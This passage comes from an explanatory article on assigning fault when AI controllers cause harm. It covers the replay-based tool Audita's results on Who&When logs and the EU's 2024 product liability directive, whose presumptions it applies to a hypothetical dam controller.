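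That protection depends on having the right rules. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the causal scores didn't change, but the findings of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Anyone who writes the standard after the accident can therefore strongly influence who is found at fault.

Audita also needs records it can replay. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita found the responsible agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly below all three versions of the judge. Even with good records, the time Audita needs roughly doubles with each extra command that might have contributed. With fourteen such commands, it took about a minute.

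### Who has to prove it?

If nobody can replay the system, a court may have to decide without a reliable counterfactual, and the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, covers software. It still requires the injured person to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But it also tells courts to presume some of this in certain circumstances:

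| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

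The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so a manufacturer that can replay its controller has a way to defend itself. A manufacturer that withholds the logs risks a presumption that its product was defective. Defendants have to disclose only evidence they have, so a manufacturer that never kept logs may escape the first presumption, though the last row may still help the injured person.

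The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to a correction published in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put them into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products, including nearly every AI controller already in use in December 2026. Courts also had some room for presumptions under that directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 ruling that allowed national courts in vaccine cases to infer both a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent indications, without a scientific consensus.

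The presumption concerns the link between the *defect* and the damage, which could make a large difference at the dam. Suppose a defect made the controller release more water than the manual required, during the storm in which following the manual would have flooded the town anyway. The manufacturer could argue that the release caused the flood but the defect only made it deeper. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. It has no matching rule for natural events, so a national court would have to decide what difference the storm makes.
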